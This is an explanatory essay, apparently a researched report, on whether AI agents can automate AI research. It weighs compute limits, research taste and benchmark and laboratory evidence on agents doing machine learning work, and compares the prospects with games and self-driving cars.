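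The estimates depend on changes over time, so they would still hold if the assumed ratio was wrong but the true ratio was constant. If the true ratio changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

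A better test would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this to be expensive. It would be cheaper, they suggest, to use AI labour in the experiment or to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The survey would be difficult to answer because, as the table shows, managers would have to distinguish a gain of 33% from one of 40%. Questions about a hundredfold increase would separate the possibilities better, but nobody has managed a laboratory that large.

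Whitfill and Wu also consider what the sign of *r* implies for a software-only intelligence explosion. If *r* is below zero, research output has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They think it implausible that ideas become easier to find, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. If *r* is above zero, an explosion is possible, provided AI labour grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

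This condition concerns growth that accelerates without end. A ceiling of 88 rules that out but still allows a very large speedup, so the size of *r* matters as well as its sign.

### Why compute might be the limit

Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the open model Tülu 3, argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that AI progress has followed growth in computing power too closely to become self-sustaining. He expects AI to get very good at improving narrow metrics through rapid trial and error. But he thinks the ideas that led to GPT-3 or the first reasoning models came from looking through data, building intuitions and committing large training runs to them. He also doubts that any leading laboratory would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of chips, because chips are so scarce there.

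One reader, who thinks a software explosion is likely, replied that *AI 2027* already accepts much of this. In the scenario, AI that automates only the engineering speeds up research about fivefold (the reader thought threefold more likely). A 25-fold speedup there requires AI that does the work of about eight million researchers and is better than people at all of AI research, including the messy parts.

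This answers Lambert's point about messiness better than his point about chips. If *a* is 0.5, labour alone can raise output 25-fold only if *r* is above about −0.22. At *r* = −1, the eight million researchers would only double it. The scenario would have to rely on AI choosing much better experiments, which isn't part of labour in the formula.

Evidence that some gains appear only at large scale also supports Lambert's view. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps a lot in large training runs but relatively little in small ones.

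Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version with the formula capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it further to 1,000 has no effect until the company gets more chips. They also suggest that the pattern could arise because developers knew their budgets would keep growing and so looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found different ones.

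Some models of takeoff leave out the compute needed for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only when AI thinking can replace human thinking, and leaves experiment compute to future research. Any intelligence explosion it predicts therefore depends on having enough chips to run the experiments.

### Ways around the limit

Labs already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones. If a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand experiments instead of one. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether labour can replace compute. But if AI learned to get the same information from runs a tenth the size of today's, that would be like having ten times as many chips, and the ceiling would rise tenfold.

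More efficient training also reduces the computing power an experiment needs. This helps less if researchers have to test ideas near the frontier, because the company will use the same efficiency to train a better frontier model. An experiment at a tenth of frontier scale will then still take a tenth as much computing power as the new frontier run. Researchers gain only if they can keep learning from models of the old size.

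They could also waste fewer runs by choosing better experiments, or move towards research that needs less computing power. Chan and colleagues mention algorithmic improvements that don't require experiments at all. Making kernels faster also takes little computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues note that some of these improvements soon run out. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

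### Cheap games and real games

Ma and Wang's Hearthstone study shows how far AI agents can get when most of their trials are cheap and a few are realistic. In Hearthstone Battlegrounds, players buy and arrange creatures that then fight automatically. Each player makes about 450 small decisions per match, and the game has almost a thousand cards and other objects that affect one another. No complete simulator existed, so agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote one, then used it to train a small neural network to play.

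The project took 20 days. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments and produced 23 successive versions of the player, each with a training stage of up to about 570,000 simulated games. They used about 19,900 chip-hours, or roughly $45,000 at $2.25 per chip-hour, plus the cost of running the agents. Training the 23 versions took less than a tenth of the chip-hours, and exploration took most of the rest, much as at OpenAI.

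The versions also played 392 real games against people online. The network made every decision, and a person only pressed the keys. The agents made 184 fixes for problems that appeared in these games, about one for every two games. They corrected 46 errors in the simulator's rules and card data, and 73 in the way they described the game to the network. Most of the other fixes were to the software that connected the network to the real game.

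Simulated scores alone would have misled the agents. The tenth version won 24.2% of its simulated games, almost twice as many as the ninth, but its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 real games. The connecting software had failed in 18 of those games. The agents also found that the new version was weak in the early and middle parts of the game, a problem the simulated test had hidden. They retrained it, and the next version's rating rose again.

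In another experiment, letting the player look ahead in copies of the game seemed to raise its win rate by 23.6 percentage points. But the copies included the random numbers that determined future events, so the player could see what would actually happen. Once the agents fixed this, the gain disappeared.

The player's rating rose from 6,000 to about 15,000, which put it among the top 100 on its server. Ma and Wang say that it plays as well as the server's best players, because its average place over its last 20 leaderboard records was 1.60, against 2.34 for the ten highest-rated players. This claim is much less well established than the player's improvement. Twenty records is a small sample, the leaderboard only estimates places from changes in rating, and the top ten may have faced stronger opponents because their ratings were higher.

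Training a network is AI research, so this is direct evidence that agents can do a lot of it when experiments cost a few dollars each. People still set the goals, settled unclear rules and sent 418 messages. The agents could also look up most of the rules, whereas there is no rulebook for how a small training run relates to a large one.

Small training runs are the closest thing AI researchers have to a simulator of frontier runs. Ma and Wang's agents got 392 checks against reality in two weeks, but a laboratory whose largest runs take three months gets only a few a year. Runs of intermediate size can partly make up for this. A run at a hundredth of frontier scale costs about $2.5 million, so a laboratory could do a hundred for the price of one frontier run.

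If mistakes in small experiments usually show up at small scale, agents could correct them much as they did in Hearthstone. If the mistakes appear only at full scale, laboratories will have to wait months for each correction, and progress will be more like that of self-driving cars, whose developers kept finding problems on real roads that had not appeared in simulation.

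## Research taste

A laboratory that can't get more chips can still progress faster by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI research skill into coding, which helps a company run experiments faster, and research taste, which helps it set directions, select experiments and learn from them.

Suppose two researchers can each run 100 small experiments a year. One in twenty of the first researcher's ideas works, compared with one in five of the second's. If each success cuts the computing power needed to train a model by 1%, the first researcher saves about 5% in a year and the second about 18%. The first would need to run four times as many experiments to match the second.

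Research taste acts like extra experiment compute. The AI Futures Project models it that way, multiplying the output of experiments by taste. Choosing experiments twice as well would also double the most that extra labour can achieve.

Hit rates capture only part of the skill. The second researcher may also stop a hopeless experiment sooner, or work out from a failure why a whole approach won't work.

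### How much do researchers differ?

The AI Futures Project assumes that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve (a lognormal distribution), so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the best researcher in a thousand (the 99.9th percentile) has a taste of 3.7.

On a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so the factor for each standard deviation is

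3.7^(1/3.09) = e^(1.308/3.09) ≈ 1.53

A researcher with better taste than 84% of the field gets 1.53 times as much from the same experiments as the median researcher, and one with better taste than about 98% gets 2.3 times as much.

These numbers rest on very little evidence. The survey data come from 12 people, and the forecasters warn against relying on them. For an earlier estimate in *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies, one where everyone was as good as the company's best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median answer was that the first company would progress 6.25 times as fast, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better choice of experiments. The respondents were guessing, because nobody has observed either kind of company.

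The model also treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' tastes, about 1.09. Raising everyone to the 99.9th percentile would then make research about 3.4 times as productive. Averaging probably undervalues the best researchers, who often choose directions for everyone else. The forecasters accept this criticism and had planned to change the calculation.

There is no evidence about research taste above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at choosing experiments. If each standard deviation makes a researcher 1.53 times better, that would put AI about 16 standard deviations above the best people. How quickly AI improves at choosing experiments strongly affects the speed of takeoff in the model.

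### Will taste fall as Go did?

Go players used to call their judgment intuition, as researchers do now. A strong player could see that a move was right without being able to explain why, and programmers couldn't turn that judgment into rules. AlphaGo Zero later learned it from the results of games against itself.

AlphaZero's network guides the search it learns from, much as researchers use their taste to choose which experiments to run. A model might improve its taste in the same way by proposing experiments and training on the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest some exercises, such as predicting the result of an experiment before it runs, or naming the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months using only what people knew before then.

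The case against is that research gives a learner far fewer results than Go does. AlphaZero learned Go from 21 million games. At $250 each, that many small training runs would cost about $5 billion, roughly what OpenAI spent on all its research computing in 2024. A rich company could now afford a fraction of those runs. But it can take years to learn whether a research direction was a good one, so no company could collect millions of such results, whatever its budget.

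It is also hard to judge a research decision by its result. Over millions of games, luck and the effects of other moves average out, but a laboratory has only a few failed directions to learn from, and each could have failed for several reasons. AlphaZero's search can also go back and try another move, while a laboratory seldom finds out how an idea it rejected would have turned out.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that it is hard to get reliable answers for training research skills. They give a 30% chance that going from superhuman coding to superhuman research will need new scientific ideas. If it does, they still expect the problem to take human researchers years, not decades. They cite as precedent the progress from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a later program that learned video games from very little practice.

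The Go comparison works best for choosing the next small experiment, where results arrive within days and a lab can collect thousands of them. It is much weaker for choosing what to work on for the next two years.

### Taste as accumulated experience

Some people doubt that a model could acquire taste once and then keep using it. The essay *You can't skip exploration* describes taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. People develop it by doing experiments in a particular field, so an expert who moves to a new field has to gain experience there before contributing much.

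The essay also compares taste to capital that loses value as the frontier moves. The training methods that Owen's interviewee saw fail on small models and later work on large ones are an example. A researcher who had learned from the small models to avoid those methods would now give bad advice.

If this is right, a model can pick up some taste from papers, laboratory notes and interviews with experts, but those sources describe older frontier research and leave out much of what the experts know. To improve further, it would have to learn from new experiments, which would use some of the computing power that better taste saves. AI would have a large advantage here, because copies of a model can share what they learn from every experiment in a company, while a human researcher sees only a few closely.

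*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that a researcher with enough taste could infer everything needed for the next design from past experiments. That could work when the old results contain the necessary information. But the transformer helps much less in small training runs than in large ones, so even a researcher with excellent taste might not have seen from small experiments how important it would become.

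### Can AI come up with good ideas?

The best-known early test is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford. They asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each and had an AI agent write ideas on the same topics. A second, overlapping group of researchers graded the ideas without knowing their source. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

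Si and his colleagues then tested whether such ideas worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, then wrote a short paper on it. When reviewers graded the results, scores for the AI ideas had fallen significantly more than scores for the human ones, and the AI's lead was gone. How new an idea sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether it works. The models in these studies are now old. The projects were also short and mostly involved prompting existing models, so the results are weak evidence about long research programmes.

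*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test. It gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. Human papers seldom share an approach even with one another, so the researchers used the overlap among human papers as a baseline. The overlap between the AI proposals and the human papers was only 18% of that baseline.

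The agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same solutions. For example, some large models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and lose time fetching the ones they need. In one paper, human researchers retrained the model to reuse experts it had recently fetched. One AI proposal kept the model unchanged and added software to predict which experts it would need next.

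A low match doesn't prove an idea is bad. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest. So Zhong and colleagues also had 11 reviewers grade 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the AI proposals 50 for expected success and the human papers 71. AI proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, at 47, so on average they don't seem to be good ideas people had overlooked.

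The comparison favours people in two ways. A published paper usually describes an idea that worked, since researchers tend to drop the failures, while nobody had tested the AI proposals. Reviewers also recognised 86% of the AI proposals as coming from AI, which may have affected their grades. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, and none was among the strongest of autumn 2026.

### Can AI pick the better idea?

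A model that is bad at coming up with research ideas might still be good at choosing between them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two competing methods from published papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. After training on 6,000 pairs of methods, and with a tool for searching earlier papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

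This is some of the best evidence for the Go argument, because the model learned from outcomes and needed only a few thousand of them. If a laboratory could test only one idea from each pair, a 77% success rate would lead it to test the better one 1.54 times as often as guessing. That improvement is about the same as one standard deviation of taste in the AI Futures Project's distribution, although the distribution is meant to cover more than picking the better of two ideas.

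The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-five experts judged 45 difficult pairs, five experts to a pair. Their majority vote was right on 22, and the AI was right on 29. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 27. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, so they might have done better with more time.

The same training barely helped an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rose from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because the model was less capable and its knowledge ended in 2021. The result fits the view that taste loses value over time, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

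The test also covers only ideas that somebody had thought of, considered worth testing and published. On 35 unpublished ideas from Si's execution study, accuracy fell to 63.6%. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) points out that forecasting results differs from choosing what a project should do next.

Nobody has a good set of correct answers for testing research taste. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* used citations as a substitute, asking models to rank 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they would gain citations. The models did badly, but nobody tested people on the same papers, and citations depend on fashion as well as merit.

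*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, instead relies on expert opinion. Ten AI safety researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one over the other. Other researchers agreed with that preference 77% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. The other models' scores were no higher than chance could produce.

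The models were scored on how well they predicted researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgment than the researchers could have scored lower because of it. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%. Such preferences would be a much noisier training signal than the result of a Go game.

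### Choosing one experiment after another

AI has done best on tests where someone else chose the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight AI research tasks, such as improving the data used to train a language model. A person or a model chose which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them every time, so coding skill made little difference. Each attempt could use one H100, a common AI chip, for 40 hours.

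At least two experts tried each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard. If a model needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40, it had a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

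Final scores improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' final scores about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The two measures can differ because improvements usually get harder to find. A model may reach the expert's score in half the time and then gain little in the remaining 20 hours.

The main test gave every participant a fixed problem and a reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely, and the experts Claude was compared with had been able to see their scores.

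None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, which may only be because 40 hours on one chip leaves little room for invention. The human experts were better at recognising when a good score was luck. The strongest expert began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

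If the researcher who wants to start training with easier passages took this kind of test, it would measure how well she designed her runs and read the results, but not whether the order of training text was worth studying. That probably explains much of the difference between TasteVal and IdeaTaste, though TasteVal also used stronger models.

### Can many cheap attempts replace good selection?

An AI with mediocre taste could make up for it by trying more ideas. If each idea has a chance *p* of working, independently of the others, the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one success is

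n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

The researcher whose ideas work one time in five needs 11 attempts, and the one whose ideas work one time in twenty needs 45. The table shows the cost of these attempts at three scales, based on the earlier prices for training runs.

| Size of each run | Cost of one | Cost of 11 | Cost of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $250 | $2,750 | $11,250 |
| A hundredth of frontier scale | $2.5 million | $27.5 million | $112.5 million |
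| Frontier scale | $250 million | $2.75 billion | $11.25 billion |

At the small scale, better taste saves $8,500, less than the average cost of one expert's attempt in TasteVal, so a laboratory might as well let an AI try everything. At frontier scale, the same difference in taste saves $8.5 billion.

Even when attempts are easy to make, more of them help only if they differ from one another. In a 2024 study, Si and colleagues had the AI generate 4,000 ideas on each topic and found only about 200 distinct ones. Zhong and colleagues made some of their sets of proposals up to 17 times larger, and the match with human research rose only a little before levelling off. Forty-five attempts may therefore contain far fewer different ideas.

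The laboratory also has to tell real successes from false ones. Suppose a test passes every idea that works and, by luck, 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 ideas from the better researcher, 20 that work and four that don't would pass. Out of 100 from the other researcher, about five of each would pass, so about half of the apparent successes would be false. If only one idea in a hundred worked, about five out of six apparent successes would be false. Repeating the promising runs would expose most of the false successes, which is cheap at $250 a run but very expensive at $250 million.

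Thinking longer may replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began predicting results and setting criteria in advance for abandoning a run. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% for 53% more money, though the confidence interval includes no gain. At these prices, buying more chip time would have been cheaper, but the extra thinking would be a bargain if each experiment cost millions.

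Making many attempts helps least with choosing a research direction, because a laboratory can follow only a few directions at once. If it can run three large projects a year, a one-in-five success rate gives it a 49% chance that at least one will work. With a one-in-twenty rate, the chance is 14%. Agents could first test parts of many more directions in small experiments, but someone would still have to judge which small results would hold up in a large project.

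## What AI's early work on machine learning shows

AI agents have now done enough machine learning work to test the comparisons with games and driving. If AI research is like a game, agents should outperform skilled people within one to three years on any task that is easy to score automatically, then keep improving. If it is like driving, agents should do impressive work but still need human supervision for years, because too many of their attempts go wrong.

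Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the systems they are measuring. Few outsiders can see inside a leading laboratory, which makes the companies' figures useful but also means hardly anyone can check them.

### Engineering tasks with a score

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, which gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine learning problems, such as writing a faster kernel. A program scored every attempt. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours for each problem, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours, spread over several attempts.

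A forecaster who relied on driving would have expected the experts to keep their lead on long attempts for many years. One who relied on games would have expected it to disappear soon, because developers could train agents on such tasks. It seems to have disappeared within about two years. In TasteVal, where attempts could use up to 40 hours of computing, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores in an estimated half of their computing time or less. (The tasks were different, so this isn't an exact comparison.)

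Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

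Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's result to 13 times that result in 11 months. The same thing happened in chess and Go once programs could learn from their own results, but nothing similar has happened in driving. Anthropic reported the result itself, and the human researcher might do much better with a few weeks instead of a few hours. Anthropic also warns that the speedup depends on how much the original code could be improved, so real training runs don't go 52 times faster. But Claude beat the human result by so much that these doubts hardly affect the comparison with games.

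Models learned to reproduce published research almost as quickly. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later.

### Automated alignment researchers

Also in April 2026, Anthropic asked agents how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem that required them to choose their own experiments. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

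The score measures how much of the strong model's ability survives weak supervision:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as many hours in total, so some of their advantage may have come from running more experiments. But a laboratory could easily afford the extra time at about $22.50 an hour.

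Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project because the agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) classify it among tasks that a computer can score. Both descriptions are accurate, because the agents chose what to try, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The agents could therefore always tell from a score whether an idea had worked. The games comparison predicts success under these conditions.

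The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. We would expect this from the comparison with driving, since self-driving cars did well in simulation long before they could handle real roads. But one project isn't enough to show how often this happens, and human researchers' small-scale results often fail to transfer too.

### The best attempt and the usual attempt

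A laboratory that can score every attempt automatically needs only one good result, unlike a passenger, who needs every trip to go well. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by giving seven models 36 tasks, including developing small models, speeding up software and writing kernels. Each attempt lasted 2 to 12 hours, and a program scored the final version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution.

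Each of the seven models tried each task three times. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, with an average score of 0.739, or 0.790 counting only the best of its three attempts at each task. The lowest average was about 0.50, but the lowest best-of-three score was about 0.67. The weaker models could often find good solutions, but less consistently.

These results resemble AI's results in games if a laboratory can run three attempts and keep the best, which is easy when the score is reliable. If nobody can tell which attempt is best, the average matters more, and the inconsistency resembles that of AI in driving.

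Li and colleagues also measured three parts of the agents' work. Execution, which means turning a proposed change into something that runs correctly, was good in every model, with scores from 0.88 to 0.97. Scores for finding a strong direction early ranged from 0.47 to 0.61. Scores for keeping gains and recovering from setbacks ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. (Each score has its own formula, so a lower number for one part doesn't prove that agents are worse at it.)

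On the model-development tasks, the agents scored highest on execution (0.985) and lowest on keeping gains and recovering from setbacks (0.743). They could nearly always produce a change that ran, but they often lost improvements they had already made. This is a particular problem for AI research, where a project may last months and build on many earlier results.

Experience didn't reliably help either. Lessons from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. Li and colleagues found that notes from earlier attempts could preserve a useful discovery or lead the agent to repeat a wrong conclusion.

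Only three of the 252 best solutions used a new approach, according to AI judges. The rest mostly adapted or combined known techniques, so Li and colleagues describe the agents as "engineering optimizers". The study doesn't show how often human experts would have invented something new on the same tasks, though in TasteVal human experts didn't invent anything new either.

### Two research questions without a score

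Kirgis and colleagues removed the score. They asked researchers for the central question of each of their unpublished papers, gave the question to an AI agent, and had the researchers grade the paper the agent wrote. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model differ from the kind it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 for using the model, chips for experiments and internet access.

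Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 12 collaborators, and nine of the 11 who answered one question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering the research required, though people fixed one bug in the software around the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

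The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled ones the researchers had started with, but the agents showed poor judgment when those ideas ran into problems. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work, although its few small experiments were far from enough to show that.

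An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and weakening their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Games offer no prediction here because there was no score to learn from. Driving predicts the outcome fairly well, since each part of the work went smoothly but the whole still needed a person in charge. However, self-driving cars usually drive well and fail in rare situations, whereas these agents failed at an ordinary part of research, in much the same way both times. Making their engineering more reliable wouldn't have fixed the papers. The agents were more like Go programs before AlphaGo, which lacked an ability that the game constantly required. The years developers spent on rare driving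 failures are therefore a poor guide to how long this weakness will last.

The study covers only two questions, and its graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. The graders had also used far more computing power and time than the AI. The core research team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and it acknowledges that this could have influenced the design. To check whether the agent software had caused the mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding agent. That agent made many of the same mistakes but had the opposite budget problem, spending nearly all of its $3,000 in just over two days. The newest models might do better than either.

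AI-written papers have sometimes passed ordinary peer review. One of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because conference reviewing is inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

### What the laboratories report

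AI's share of the work inside the laboratories has risen very quickly. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generates about half of new code at Google. The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In ordinary software development, the amount of code usually grew much more than the output of finished products.

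Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. One open-ended problem was to find out why a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. The problem was open-ended because nobody knew where to look, but everyone could see when the jobs stopped crashing. The questions in the NeurIPS papers had no such clear sign that they had been answered.

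Anthropic's automation index covers more than code. Mint reports that the share of the company's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds the company's cautions that no standard method exists for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks.

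The rise from 1% to 26% is much faster than anything in driving, but people supervised even the work that Claude led. Six months of data can't show whether they will have to keep supervising for one more year or ten, so the index is weak evidence for either comparison.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work but seldom did high-level planning.

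OpenAI's agents also needed a lot of human help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful runs over six months included at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. This suggests the agents weren't ready to do tasks of that length unsupervised.

OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved the code for running finished models. If AI simply did best where results are easy to check, we would expect the reverse, because engineers can time and test that code. Monitoring tasks may be shorter, and code for running models is complicated and has usually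 been improved many times.

### Is progress on OpenAI's own tasks flat?

Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He estimates that the 80% time horizon on its research tasks was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026 and was similar in July alone. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

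In November, Naam put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolating from METR's chart gives a horizon of almost nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project, and an expert who knows the work might be up to ten times as fast. If that explained a full factor of ten, a gap of about 3.3 times would remain.

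A horizon that hardly grew would strongly favour driving as the predictor. But the 80% horizon is a fragile measure when AI fails 14% of even the shortest tasks. A few badly worded requests could change it a lot, even though they have little to do with whether AI can handle longer research.

Success on longer tasks has grown much faster. According to Udinmwen, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

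METR's logistic curve can turn these gains into a doubling time. For the shorter tasks, the odds of success rose from 23:77 to 46:54, a factor of about 2.9. With the curve's usual slope of 0.6, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The agents therefore gained ln(2.9)/0.6, or about 1.7 doublings, in seven months. The same calculation for the longer tasks gives about 2.1 doublings. These results imply one doubling every three to four months, about the same rate as on METR's tasks.

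On this calculation, the agents' 50% horizon in October was a little over two hours. The best models' reported horizon on METR's tasks was about a working week, roughly four doublings longer. Performance on OpenAI's real research tasks would then be about 16 months behind the benchmark, with progress at a similar speed. This gap is large, but far smaller than the difference in growth between software and Tesla's driving system.

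The calculation isn't conclusive. OpenAI measured its own agents, and its researchers may have learned to give them more suitable tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved. Naam is right that people need high success rates before they stop supervising. His data therefore support using driving to predict how much supervision agents need now, but not how fast that need will fall.

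### Is the research itself going faster?

A laboratory can automate more tasks without making faster progress, so METR tried to measure the progress directly. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The main finding, published in November 2026, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

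Anthropic's earlier estimates were below a doubling. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites figures of at least 1.5 in September and then about 1.7. METR's number is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Without those unreleased models, an observer could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

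METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's rough guess was that tripling the pace of research labour makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast, so METR's estimate would imply that AI slightly more than triples the labour. Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

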